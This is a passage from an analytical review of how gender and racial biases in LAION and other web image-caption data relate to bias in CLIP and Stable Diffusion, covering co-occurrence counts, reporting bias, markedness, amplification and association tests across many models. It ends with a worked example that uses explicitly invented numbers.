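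The evidence for pairs is weaker. Qu and Xie calculated PMI from LAION in both cases, yet LLaVA's results with OpenAI's CLIP looked almost the same as with the LAION version. They see this as a sign that the two training sets have similar rare and common pairs. But both versions of LLaVA use the same kind of language model, which could produce the same pattern whatever data CLIP had learned from. Running the pasted-object test on OpenAI's CLIP without LLaVA, still using LAION's PMI values, would avoid this problem.

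Two data sets can also have similar frequencies for "man" and "nurse" but differ in how often the two appear together. A researcher can calculate the PMI in several public sets and use only the pairs that are clearly high in all of them or clearly low in all of them. Counting what is in the pictures would also help, because some images have no concept in common with their captions. Udandarao and colleagues found this in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, another public set. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a public collection of 128 million image-text pairs with detailed annotations of the concepts in each, which would make such counts easier.

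With a closed model, researchers must therefore rely mostly on the test itself. They show the model the same object or role in common and rare pairings and measure the difference in accuracy. If accuracy drops for pairs that are rare in public data, the public counts predicted the drop, but the model's own training data may not be the cause, since unusual pictures can be hard for other reasons. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may handle rare pairs well, or the pairs may not be rare in its training data, and public counts alone aren't enough to determine which.

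## Gender in LAION captions and images, and in the models trained on them

Many captions don't say whether the people in a picture are men or women, so counting caption words misses some of what a model can learn about gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues instead labelled the people in the pictures. This let them compare the share of women in the pictures for each job or social role with how strongly CLIP associates that role with women.

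### Labelling 200 million people

The researchers could get only about 376 million of LAION-400M's image-caption pairs because some of the images were no longer online. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels for smaller boxes didn't reliably agree with human labels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

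To label gender, the researchers had three chat models that accept images sort a sample of three million boxes into men, women, both or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used most of them to train a smaller, faster model, which then labelled all 199.9 million boxes. On boxes held back from training, the smaller model agreed with the chat models 97% of the time.

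That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the held-back boxes came mostly from the 73% of the sample on which all the chat models had agreed, which was easier to label. Comparisons with human labels are more informative. The model matched them 95% of the time in one public set of photographs and 90% in another, where the researchers suspect that about a tenth of the human labels are wrong. The labels record how people look to others, not how they identify, and leave out non-binary people.

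Race and ethnicity were harder to label. The researchers searched the captions for country names and related words, took a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept only those that all three chat models assigned to the group suggested by the caption. That left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category. The smaller model therefore learned to recognise Latino people from the few whose appearance was typical enough for all three chat models to label them Latino, and it may miss many others. The smaller model labelled 87% of the test boxes correctly.

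Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. The model could not assign a race for more than half of the boxes. It put White people in the unclear category more often than others, so their real share is probably higher. The same method gave similar proportions for CC12M, a smaller web data set.

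### Crime words and base rates

The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and checked who appeared in the pictures, leaving out those with unclear or mixed labels. If a group normally makes up a share p of the data and a share q of the pictures with crime words, then

relative change = q / p − 1

The ratio q / p is also the ratio inside the PMI, so a relative change of zero means a PMI of zero.

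Men make up 42 / (42 + 35), or 55%, of the boxes labelled as men or women. The relative change for men was +57%, which raises their share to 55% × 1.57, or about 86%. Women's share falls from 45% to 14%, less than a third of their base rate. These figures are approximate because the base rates are for people, while the researchers counted pictures.

The paper doesn't specify whether the normal shares include unclear cases. If they do, men's share rises from 42% to only 66%, and leaving out the unclear pictures would alone account for more than half of the increase. But the race figures can't add up to 100% in that case, so 86% is probably closer.

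The relative change was +206% for Middle Eastern people, +51% for Black people, between +13% and +20% for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people, and −22% for both White and East Asian people. These percentages are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. Men start at 55% and can't go above 100%, so their share could rise by at most 83%, while a group that makes up 3% of the data could appear more than 30 times as often as expected.

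A crime word in a caption doesn't mean the person pictured is a criminal, because "arrest" and "prosecution" also go with police officers and lawyers, and "battery" and "assassin" can refer to phones and video games. But CLIP learns from the pairing regardless of the reason for it. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that OpenAI's CLIP put 16.5% of pictures of men into classes such as "thief" and "criminal", compared with 9.8% of pictures of women. This gender difference is in the same direction as the one in the LAION counts, although OpenAI's model was trained on different data.

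Captions of pictures with men were also more negative in general: excluding neutral captions, 33% were negative for men and 21% for women. Men therefore appear more often but have less pleasant captions. If a model associated groups with pleasant words because of frequency alone, it would favour men, whereas if it learned from co-occurrence with pleasant and unpleasant words, it should favour women. Captions with women did score higher for hate speech, which fits the detection program's focus on hatred of women.

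### Comparing the data with the models

The researchers tested how well these counts predict the gender associations of models. They started with 3,710 words from two lists. Most were social roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The second list, So-B-IT, also includes many adjectives. They dropped words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second. For each word, they then did the following:

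1. They found all captions that contained the word and kept the pictures that showed only women or only men.
2. They calculated the share of these pictures that showed women.
3. They used a single-word version of the embedding association test to measure how much closer the word lies to test pictures of women than to test pictures of men. This is CLIP's lean for that word.

A straight-line fit was used to predict CLIP's lean from the share of women. For the social roles, R² was 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71 on three sets of test pictures. It was highest for pictures from LAION, perhaps because these show the same kinds of clothes and settings as the training pictures. Twelve CLIP models trained on LAION-400M gave similar results. The fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, probably because captions often use adjectives for things other than people.

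The researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted how many of the generated people were women. In the comparison with LAION-400M counts, R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for another. These versions were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, so the LAION-400M counts are only a stand-in for their training data.

A perfectly trained CLIP, which scores pictures and words by their PMI, would show such a relation. If s is the share of women in a word's pictures and w is the share of women overall, CLIP's lean towards women would be

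PMI(word, women) − PMI(word, men) = log( s / (1 − s) ) − log( w / (1 − w) )

The last term is the same for every word, so women's smaller share of the data would shift all the points equally and not affect R². The other term rises slowly in the middle and steeply at the ends. It grows by 0.4 when the share of women goes from 50% to 60%, and by 2.5 when it goes from 89% to 99%. The researchers found that CLIP's lean became steeper for very male words, but fitting a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

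The formula also predicts that a word that appears equally often with men and women will lean slightly towards women, because women are the smaller group in the data. In CLIP, such words tended to lean towards men. Direct co-occurrence doesn't explain this, though the choice of test pictures might.

### What the fit explains

The paper concludes that direct co-occurrence can linearly explain 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. "Explain" here refers to a reduction in squared prediction error. With an R² of 0.64, the line's squared errors are 64% smaller than those from predicting the average lean for every word, but its typical error is still 60% as large. The share of women therefore predicts much of the overall pattern, but predictions for a single word remain quite uncertain.

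A good fit doesn't show that the share of women causes the lean. Pictures of ballerinas contain more women than most pictures, but also more tutus and stages. CLIP may associate "ballerina" mainly with the clothes, and place the word near any picture of a woman in a similar dress. Changing the share of women while keeping the clothes the same might then have little effect on the lean. To test whether the share is a cause, researchers would have to change it and retrain the model.

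So-B-IT also includes words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "princess". CLIP should place that word near women, and the association improves the fit but isn't a stereotype.

The researchers counted only direct co-occurrence and left indirect links for later work. For example, captions with "welder" might mostly go with pictures of sparks and helmets. If helmets appear with men elsewhere in the data, CLIP could place "welder" near men even if its training data included hardly any male welders. The researchers consider such links the most promising explanation for the part of the bias that the line doesn't predict.

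The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. This is a serious gap, because the crime words suggest that racial associations in the data are strong.

### Rarer categories

The paper doesn't report whether the fit is worse for rarer words, but sampling error alone should make it worse. Suppose a word appears in 100 captions and 40 of the pictures show only men or only women. The share of those 40 that show women has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a word that appears in 10,000 captions. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across words, an error of 8 points would reduce an R² of 0.71 to about 0.61.

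CLIP probably also learns rare words less well, so its gender associations for them may follow the data less closely even when the counts are accurate. A researcher could separate this effect from chance by taking common words and recalculating the share of women from only 40 pictures each. If rare words still fit worse than these, the difference must come from the model. The cutoff at 100 captions removed nearly a third of the words, and the existing results do not cover them.

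Separate tests with 59 crime words and 42 personality traits gave only weak correlations. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words, but a small sample makes a correlation uncertain and doesn't by itself make it low. For the crime words, a likelier reason is that all but one lean male in both the data and CLIP, which leaves little variation to predict.

The weak fit may also be a frequency effect, because the researchers measured the data differently in these tests. They subtracted a word's frequency in captions of men's pictures from its frequency in captions of women's pictures, which gives common words more extreme scores than rare ones. A word that appears once per million captions for women and three times for men scores −2 per million. A word that appears 100 times for women and 110 times for men scores −10, although it is far less specific to men.

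### Counting pronouns instead of people

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) selected LAION-400M captions that contained an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronouns were female in 69.0% of cases for "nurse", 43.6% for "assistant", 32.6% for "farmer" and 25.8% for "CEO".

These shares are hard to interpret without the base rate, which the paper's table doesn't give. In the Wikipedia text used for the shuffling experiments, only about a quarter of the gender words were female. If LAION's pronouns were equally uneven, "CEO" would have no male lean, and "assistant" would lean clearly female. In the image labels, however, women make up 45% of the people with a clear gender, so 25.8% is low by comparison.

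Pronoun counts also miss most captions that identify a person only by name, as captions about CEOs often do. When a caption does include a pronoun, it may refer to someone else, such as a nurse's patient. Image counts have a similar problem, because a picture with "nurse" in the caption may show only the patient. But image counts include people whose gender the caption leaves out.

Hamidieh and colleagues also looked at some of the pictures and found that most of those with "nurse" in the caption showed women. They suggest that such patterns explain the stereotypes they found in a CLIP model trained on LAION. But that model was trained on about two billion image-caption pairs, while the counts come from LAION-400M, so the researchers didn't measure the link directly.

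### What captions leave out

People don't describe everything they see, and the resulting gap between what is true and what they write is called reporting bias. For example, people write about murder more often than about breathing, because everyone knows that people breathe. According to *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015), captions in one set of photographs mentioned an average of 2.7 of the roughly 8 main objects in each picture.

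Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rules, which say that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A person who posts a photograph from a stadium will write "at the game today!" and not count the 37 people standing behind the field. The researchers estimate that in a LAION set of two billion image-caption pairs, only 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other, and 1.7% give a count that matches the picture.

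Collecting more captions doesn't solve the problem, because people leave out the same things in each new batch. Models trained on more data did not gain the missing skills, and adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. Giving annotators more detailed instructions for the same photographs did help, and they mentioned positions and numbers two to three times as often.

The same rules should apply to gender, which Kamath and colleagues didn't study. A writer who expects a mechanic to be a man has little reason to write "male mechanic", but is more likely to write "female mechanic" when the mechanic is a woman. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this pattern in LAION. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across 62 occupations, captions were also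 less likely to state that someone was a woman when the occupation had a higher share of women.

Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs of mechanics show women. At these rates, the captions state the gender of about 14 women and 24 men. A researcher who counts only the captions would conclude that 36% of the mechanics are women, instead of 20%. Reporting bias can therefore make a job look more balanced in captions than in the pictures. Pronouns may be less affected, since writers use "he" and "she" for grammatical reasons as well as to point out something unusual.

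The effect on CLIP is smaller than the effect on word counts, because CLIP also receives the picture. A caption that says only "mechanic" still pairs that word with the man in the photograph. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found reporting bias in LAION's colour words too, and concluded that a lack of such bias could not explain why models trained on images and text do well on visual language tasks.

### When CLIP chooses "person"

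Linguists call the form with an extra label "marked" and the plain form "unmarked", as with "lioness" and "lion". Some explain the difference by frequency, with the more common form going unmarked. The same idea came up in the debate about the race IAT. *Marked Personas* (2023) notes that American texts usually mention race only when someone isn't White.

In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether OpenAI's CLIP has a similar default. They compared each of 86,744 face pictures with the text "a photo of a person" and with versions that added a race, a gender or an age. They counted a face as unmarked if the plain version had the highest cosine similarity to the picture.

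White faces were unmarked by race 47.9% of the time, compared with 5% or less for Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. Men were unmarked by gender 26.7% of the time, and women 15.2%. People in their thirties were unmarked by age about 58% of the time, compared with under 1% for children younger than ten. The researchers balanced the number of faces in each group, so the makeup of the test set can't explain the differences.

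Base rates in the training data could produce part of this pattern even in a perfectly trained CLIP. Suppose writers use "White person" only for White people and "person" for everyone equally. A White face then raises the probability of the caption "White person" more than that of "person", by a factor of one divided by White people's share of all people. In LAION, White people make up at least 56% of those with a race label, so the factor is at most 1.8. Black people make up about 14%, so the factor for them is about 7. "White person" therefore has only a small advantage over "person" for White faces, and a little noise could be enough to make "person" score higher.

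Reporting bias would reduce the advantage further. If writers use "person" for White people and "Black person" for Black people, "person" becomes more closely associated with White faces.

The results for gender suggest that base rates aren't the whole explanation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* attributes CLIP's male default to the larger number of men in the data. But with 55% men and 45% women, the factors (1 divided by each share) are 1.8 and 2.2, a small difference compared with the result that men's faces were unmarked almost twice as often as women's. Captions that state women's gender more often than men's could account for the rest. However, the LAION shares are only a rough guide to the data used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

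The results also depend on the pictures. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person". CLIP scored the version without "white" higher for 51% and 54% of White faces in two sets of pictures, but for only 33% in a third.

The image generator Stable Diffusion has a similar default. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared the model's pictures for "a person" with its pictures for more specific prompts, and found that the "person" pictures were most similar to those of light-skinned Western men. The comparison relied on CLIP embeddings, which have biases of their own, so the researchers themselves also rated the similarity of some of the pictures.

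### Whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates

If a generator simply copied its training data, the share of women among its engineers should match the share in the training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. They measured the exaggeration, which researchers call bias amplification, as

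amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. For engineers this gives 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

The study used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", for each of the 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures per prompt. It compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 points.

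None of the prompts mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and the share of women differs between captions that state a gender and captions that don't. In the example with 100 mechanics, the captions that don't state a gender belong to about 6 women and 56 men, so only 10% of these mechanics are women. A model that has learned the data perfectly should therefore generate 10% women for the prompt "a mechanic". It would seem to exaggerate the imbalance if compared with all the training pictures, of which 20% show women. The real figures for engineers are similar. Women made up 40% of the engineers when the caption stated a gender and 10% when it didn't, and they also made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures.

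The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Captions compared with the prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender information | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender information | 4.35 |
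| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

Choosing similar captions helps because a word can have several meanings. "President" in a random caption may refer to the head of a local business association, but Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state.

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when Seshadri and colleagues make both changes to the captions, leaving 4.35 points. The remainder varies by prompt. It is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which could be due to chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Wording can also change which gender appears more often, as a "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, while an attorney "at work" was usually a woman.

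The figure of 0.68 is low partly because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model generated the stated gender 98% of the time. Among captions without gender information, the average was 2.05 points, which is still small and suggests that the model mostly reproduces its data when the wording is the same.

But users of an image generator don't write prompts to match its training captions, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. The study changes the explanation for this result and may also change the remedy. Rewriting captions to state everyone's gender equally often might help.

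Amplification is compatible with the R² of about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion, because R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope. If the training shares for four jobs were 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% women, and the generated shares were 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, R² would be 1 although the average amplification was 15 points. The training counts can therefore predict which jobs lean male or female even when the model exaggerates every gap.

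The two studies also support each other. Girrbach and colleagues used all captions that contained a word, whether or not they mentioned gender, but their prompts never mentioned it. They suspect that the relation between gender shares in the data and in Stable Diffusion's images is an S-shaped curve, with the generated shares closer to 0% or 100%. Captions that mention gender when it is unusual for the occupation would produce such a curve. A 20% share of women among mechanics in the data would become 10% in the generated images, and an 80% share among nurses would become 90% if captions pointed out male nurses just as often. Some of the variation that the straight line doesn't predict may therefore arise because some captions mention gender and the prompts don't.

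One of their findings doesn't fit this explanation. Many roles that were mostly women in the data still produced mostly pictures of men. If captions mainly mentioned the rarer gender, the pictures for these roles should have shown an even higher share of women than the data. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose majority gender switched between the data and the pictures, so their average may understate how far the model shifts towards men.

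Writers may state women's gender more often than men's even in jobs where women are the majority. The shift could also come from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a CLIP model with undisclosed training data. Researchers could test the caption explanation by recalculating the share of women in each role using only the LAION captions that don't mention gender. If roles such as these then had a majority of men, the captions would explain the shift; otherwise, the cause would have to be elsewhere.

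## Association tests on 131 CLIP models

Counts from LAION predict much of the gender lean in models trained on LAION. Ghate and colleagues studied the influence of training data in another way, by comparing 131 CLIP models that various developers had trained on 26 data sets using 55 architectures. The models ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers ran the same 26 embedding association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 scores. They did not count anything in the captions, so their results can show that the choice of data set matters but not which feature of the data is responsible.

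All the tests measure which of two groups lies closer to pleasant things. A positive score means that flowers lie closer than insects, musical instruments than weapons, White people than Black people, women than men, or young people than old people. The groups can be pictures or text, and so can the pleasant and unpleasant things, which makes four combinations. When the groups are text, some tests use first names and others use other words for the group. The table shows how many tests use names and the average scores across all models.

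| Comparison | Tests | Tests with names | Mean score (d) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 4 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| White and Black people | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women and men | 6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young and old people | 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

About 79% of the scores were positive. The scores for people were much lower than those for flowers and instruments, and varied more across models and tests.

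### The training set as a predictor

To find out which features of a model predict its scores, the researchers fitted a regression to all 3,406 of them:

score = baseline for the type of test + architecture + training set + a × log(model size) + b × log(data set size) + error

The baseline accounts for flower tests giving high scores in almost every model. The slopes for the two sizes can also vary between types of test. Each family of training sets has a coefficient. This is the average difference in score between models trained on that family and models trained on the reference set, CC12M, if everything else in the formula is equal. CC12M contains about 12 million image-caption pairs from the web. Ghate and colleagues chose it as the reference because they expected models trained on it to have the lowest scores.

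| Training set | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |
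| CC12M | 0 (reference) | |

Every data set except YFCC15M, a collection of Flickr photographs, differed from CC12M at the significance level the researchers required (p < 0.01). Architecture, model size and data set size had no significant effect at that level. Data set size (p = 0.037) and one family of architectures (p = 0.041) would be significant at the more usual level of 0.05. Model size had almost no effect on average (p = 0.589).

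Seven of the nine coefficients lie between 0.31 and 0.40, so the choice among most of the large web collections made little difference. The result depends mainly on the low scores of CC12M and the high scores of DFN.

The effects of model size could also cancel out across training sets, leaving a coefficient near zero. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared small and large versions of OpenAI's CLIP with small and large models trained on LAION. It measured how often each model matched portraits with captions about criminals, then calculated the skew, which is the relative difference between groups. For example, if a model does this for 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is 0.5. Gender skew fell from 1.19 in the small version of OpenAI's CLIP to 0.23 in the large one, but rose from 0.45 to 2.18 in the models trained on LAION-400M. The regression estimates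 a single average slope for model size across all training sets, so it would miss much of a pattern like this.

Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that the source of the data matters most, but their evidence comes from only six models. The direction of some effects also depended on the test pictures. For example, when the LAION set grew from 400 million to two billion pairs, the large model's gender skew rose from 2.18 to 2.65 on cropped portraits but fell from 3.10 to 1.24 on photographs with a background.

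### Filtering for quality

DFN stands for data filtering networks, neural networks that select which image-caption pairs to keep. Models trained on the resulting data sets are very accurate, and one classified 84.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for performance tends to increase bias, and that filtering by neural networks increases it further.

The coefficients only partly support this. DFN and DataComp are both filtered from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp's coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's (0.360 and 0.399), but it should be higher if filtering in general raised the scores. The comparison is less clear because the CommonPool family includes models trained on filtered versions as well as unfiltered ones. DFN's coefficient is clearly higher, but the model list of OpenCLIP, the open-source project that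 supplied most of the models, contains only four DFN models.

The regression also combines the tests about people with those about flowers and weapons. Models that performed better on 35 standard tasks also scored higher on the flower and weapon tests, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects, depending on the combination of pictures and text, and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons. A model that places weapons close to unpleasant things has learned how people see weapons, which few would call a social bias. DFN's high coefficient may partly come from these tests. For gender, the correlation was negative in two combinations (−0.51 and −0.27), so better models favoured women less. For race, it was positive in one combination (0.35). Most of the other correlations for people were not significant. Repeating the regression with only the tests about people would show how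 much of DFN's lead remains.

### Names missing from CC12M

The low scores of CC12M could come from the way Google researchers prepared its captions. To protect people's privacy, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (*Conceptual 12M*, 2021) used a program to find people's names and replaced each one with the same marker for a person, which changed about 25% of the captions. They otherwise left the captions almost as they were. Words such as "man", "woman", "black" and "white" stayed in, although Ghate and colleagues suggest that the preparation also removed mentions of social groups. Some names of fictional characters also stayed in, such as "pooh", which appears 7,286 times.

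A model trained on these captions has had little chance to learn what "Latoya" or "Wendy" refers to, and if it gives both names similar scores, this is the reason. Ghate and colleagues suggest that replacing names may reduce bias, though they leave its full effect to later work. A low score on a name test would be poor evidence that the replacement works, since the model could still treat photographs of Black and White people differently.

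If missing names fully explained the CC12M models' low scores, the scores would be low only on the eight tests with names. This can't be checked from the paper because it gives one coefficient per training set for all 26 tests together. The group sizes in the regression output imply that even the baselines combine name tests with tests that use other words for the same groups.

However, names are probably not the whole explanation. Every model was given all 26 tests, so a coefficient is roughly an average over them. For the eight name tests alone to produce an average gap of 0.35, the gap in each would have to be about 1.1, which is implausibly large when the average scores for race, gender and age are all below 0.4. If CC12M models scored zero on the name tests and other models averaged 0.5, those tests would contribute 0.15 to the coefficient, less than half the coefficient of most training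 sets.

The rest could come from the tests about flowers and weapons. CC12M is small, and the model trained on it is probably among the weaker ones. If it scored 0.5 lower on those eight tests, that would add another 0.15. Together, the two effects would roughly match MetaCLIP's coefficient of 0.314, even if CC12M models treated photographs of people just like other models do. These gaps of 0.5 are guesses, but they show how a low coefficient could arise without any reduction in social bias. The data may also really be more balanced. Changpinyo and colleagues found no large biases in which words appear alongside words for gender, age and race, though they called this check preliminary.

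The reference is also less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. OpenCLIP lists two CC12M models, but both load the same file of trained weights, so the reference probably comes from a single training run. The regression has no term for differences between individual models, so if this run happened to score low on many tests, the regression would treat each low score as separate evidence about CC12M.

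The best available comparison for the CC12M model would be OpenCLIP's model trained on YFCC15M, which has the same architecture. The two datasets are about the same size, but only CC12M had names replaced in its captions. If missing names matter, the CC12M model should fall behind the YFCC15M model mainly on the name tests. Ghate and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check this without training any models.

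### Choosing pleasant and unpleasant things

The study also shows how much a score depends on the stimuli. Ghate and colleagues first ran the tests with pleasant and unpleasant stimuli from earlier studies. They then replaced these with the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from two collections that people had rated, one of about 20,000 words and one of 900 pictures. They put each word into six neutral sentences, such as "This is the word happy".

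In the text-only tests, the variance of the scores fell by 34%, so a good part of the earlier variation between models and tests came from the particular words. Across all 26 tests, it fell by only 4.8%, from 0.62 to 0.59, which means the change made much less difference in the tests with pictures.

The share of scores that matched human stereotypes with an effect size of at least 0.2 also rose, from 67.9% to 70.2%, which the researchers treat as an improvement. But the tests are meant to find out whether models share these stereotypes, so finding more of them doesn't show that a test has become more accurate. The drop in variance is the better argument for the new stimuli, though it could also mean that the new words are less sensitive to real differences between models.

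Ratings ensure that the words are pleasant or unpleasant, but not that they are equally common. The pleasant words include "happy" and "love", which must be far more common in captions than unpleasant ones such as "cholera" and "shitload". Some stimuli are also connected to the groups in the tests. Six of the 25 unpleasant words concern killing or terrorism, such as "murderer", "homicidal" and "genocide". In LAION, captions with crime words mostly accompany pictures of men, so these words may produce part of the preference for women. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies, so they are a poor choice for a test about race.

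For race, changing the stimuli reversed the result. When photographs represented the groups and words represented pleasantness, the average model placed Black people closer to the pleasant words, but when pictures also represented pleasantness, it placed White people closer to the pleasant pictures.

### Old names and old faces

Age bias also changed direction. The models favoured the young when tested with names, but with photographs they favoured the old, whether pictures or words represented pleasantness. The average of 0.01 in the table is close to zero because these opposite results cancel out. The models favoured older people in photographs even though the pleasant pictures included two of babies, which one might expect to help the young.

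Ghate and colleagues suggest that frequency may be one reason. The names used for old people are often less common, so the models may represent them inaccurately, whereas a photograph can show more about a person's age. This is plausible given the results for rare names in language models, but the researchers did not count how often the names occur. They list stimulus frequency among the things future studies should control.

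Frequency is only one possible reason. An old-fashioned name may suggest something different from an old face, and the people in web photographs may not be typical. Older people may appear mostly in family pictures and portraits with cheerful captions, while their names may appear in obituaries and historical records. Both tests could then reflect the training data correctly.

### Text and image tests of the same model

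Differences in training data can't explain why two tests of the same model disagree. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports six common association tests on one CLIP model, each run once with text only and once with pictures only. With text, the gender and science test showed a large, significant effect against the stereotype, linking women with science and men with the liberal arts. With pictures, the effect was small, stereotypical and not significant. The gender and career test gave a significant stereotypical result with pictures, while the clearest results with text were for science and race. The paper counts any p-value under 0.1 as significant, which is a lenient threshold.

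The likely explanation is that CLIP's training compares images with captions, but never two captions or two images directly. The theoretical result that a perfectly trained CLIP scores pairs by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) also applies only to image-caption pairs. Two captions may have similar embeddings because they go with similar images, or because they have similar wording or share rare words. Training corrects this similarity only if it affects how the captions match images.

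Half of the tests by Ghate and colleagues compare text with text or images with images. Tests that compare images with text are better for relating scores to co-occurrence in the training data. They also resemble how people use CLIP, for instance to search for pictures by typing a description. They still have problems, as the opposite race results show, but the training objective at least predicts what their scores should be.

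Zhang and colleagues conclude that this disagreement could be a problem for some methods of removing bias, which assume that bias has the same form in text and image embeddings or correct only one of them. If the biases differ, a correction that works for captions may leave the bias in images unchanged and make captions and images match less well.

### Different photographs and later systems

Even among tests that use photographs, the choice of photographs can change which model looks most biased. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 CLIP models on 4,614 captioned photographs of people. It measured gender bias as the difference in a model's success at finding the right caption between pictures of men and pictures of women, both for the whole set and for groups of similar photographs.

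The models' gender-bias rankings differed between groups of pictures, which suggests that bias is not a stable property of a model. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole set had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The rank correlation with overall gender bias was 0.59 for pictures with watermarks, but only 0.29 for music, 0.16 for people walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because the researchers accepted groups with as few as 100 photographs. Their study measures accuracy rather than associations with pleasant things, but a small set of stimuli could make association scores unstable in the same way.

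Ramos and colleagues then tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to systems built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy, connected each one to the same language model, and trained the connection so that the system could describe pictures and answer questions about them. They compared the bias of each CLIP model with that of the system built on it, using 28 combinations of measures and social groups. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and most were weak.

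With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The researchers also found that the embeddings the language model received became much more alike across the ten systems after training, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. This left little room for differences between the original CLIP models to affect the answers, which is a reason to expect a weak relationship.

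Bias scores predict behaviour much better when CLIP is used without further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how close individual face pictures lay to 25 positive and 25 negative words. For each picture, they then retrieved the 500 closest texts from a collection based on about 20,000 words, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words those texts were based on. This was one of eight experiments, some of which retrieved pictures for texts instead. Across 114 analyses with three models and six groups, the rank correlation between the bias score and the outcome averaged 0.83.

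A high correlation is expected here because both measures use the same cosines. A picture close to "happy" and far from "murderer" will also tend to retrieve other pleasant words. However, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues report a weaker correlation for groups that are underrepresented in training data, so a bias score may be a poorer guide to how a model treats those groups.

### A frequency-aware test with invented numbers

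None of these studies adjusted names' scores for how common the names are. The example below uses invented numbers to show one way to do this. It adapts the regression that estimated the race IAT effect at equal familiarity, but each data point is a name instead of a participant.

Suppose a researcher tests four Black and four White names in a CLIP model. For each name, she counts the training captions that use it as a person's name. She also calculates s, the name's mean cosine similarity with pleasant pictures minus its mean cosine similarity with unpleasant ones.

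| Name | Captions | log₁₀ of captions | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name 1 | 100 | 2 | −0.008 |
| Black name 2 | 1,000 | 3 | −0.004 |
| Black name 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.000 |
| Black name 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.012 |
| White name 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 |
| White name 2 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.020 |
| White name 3 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.014 |
| White name 4 | 100,000 | 5 | 0.023 |

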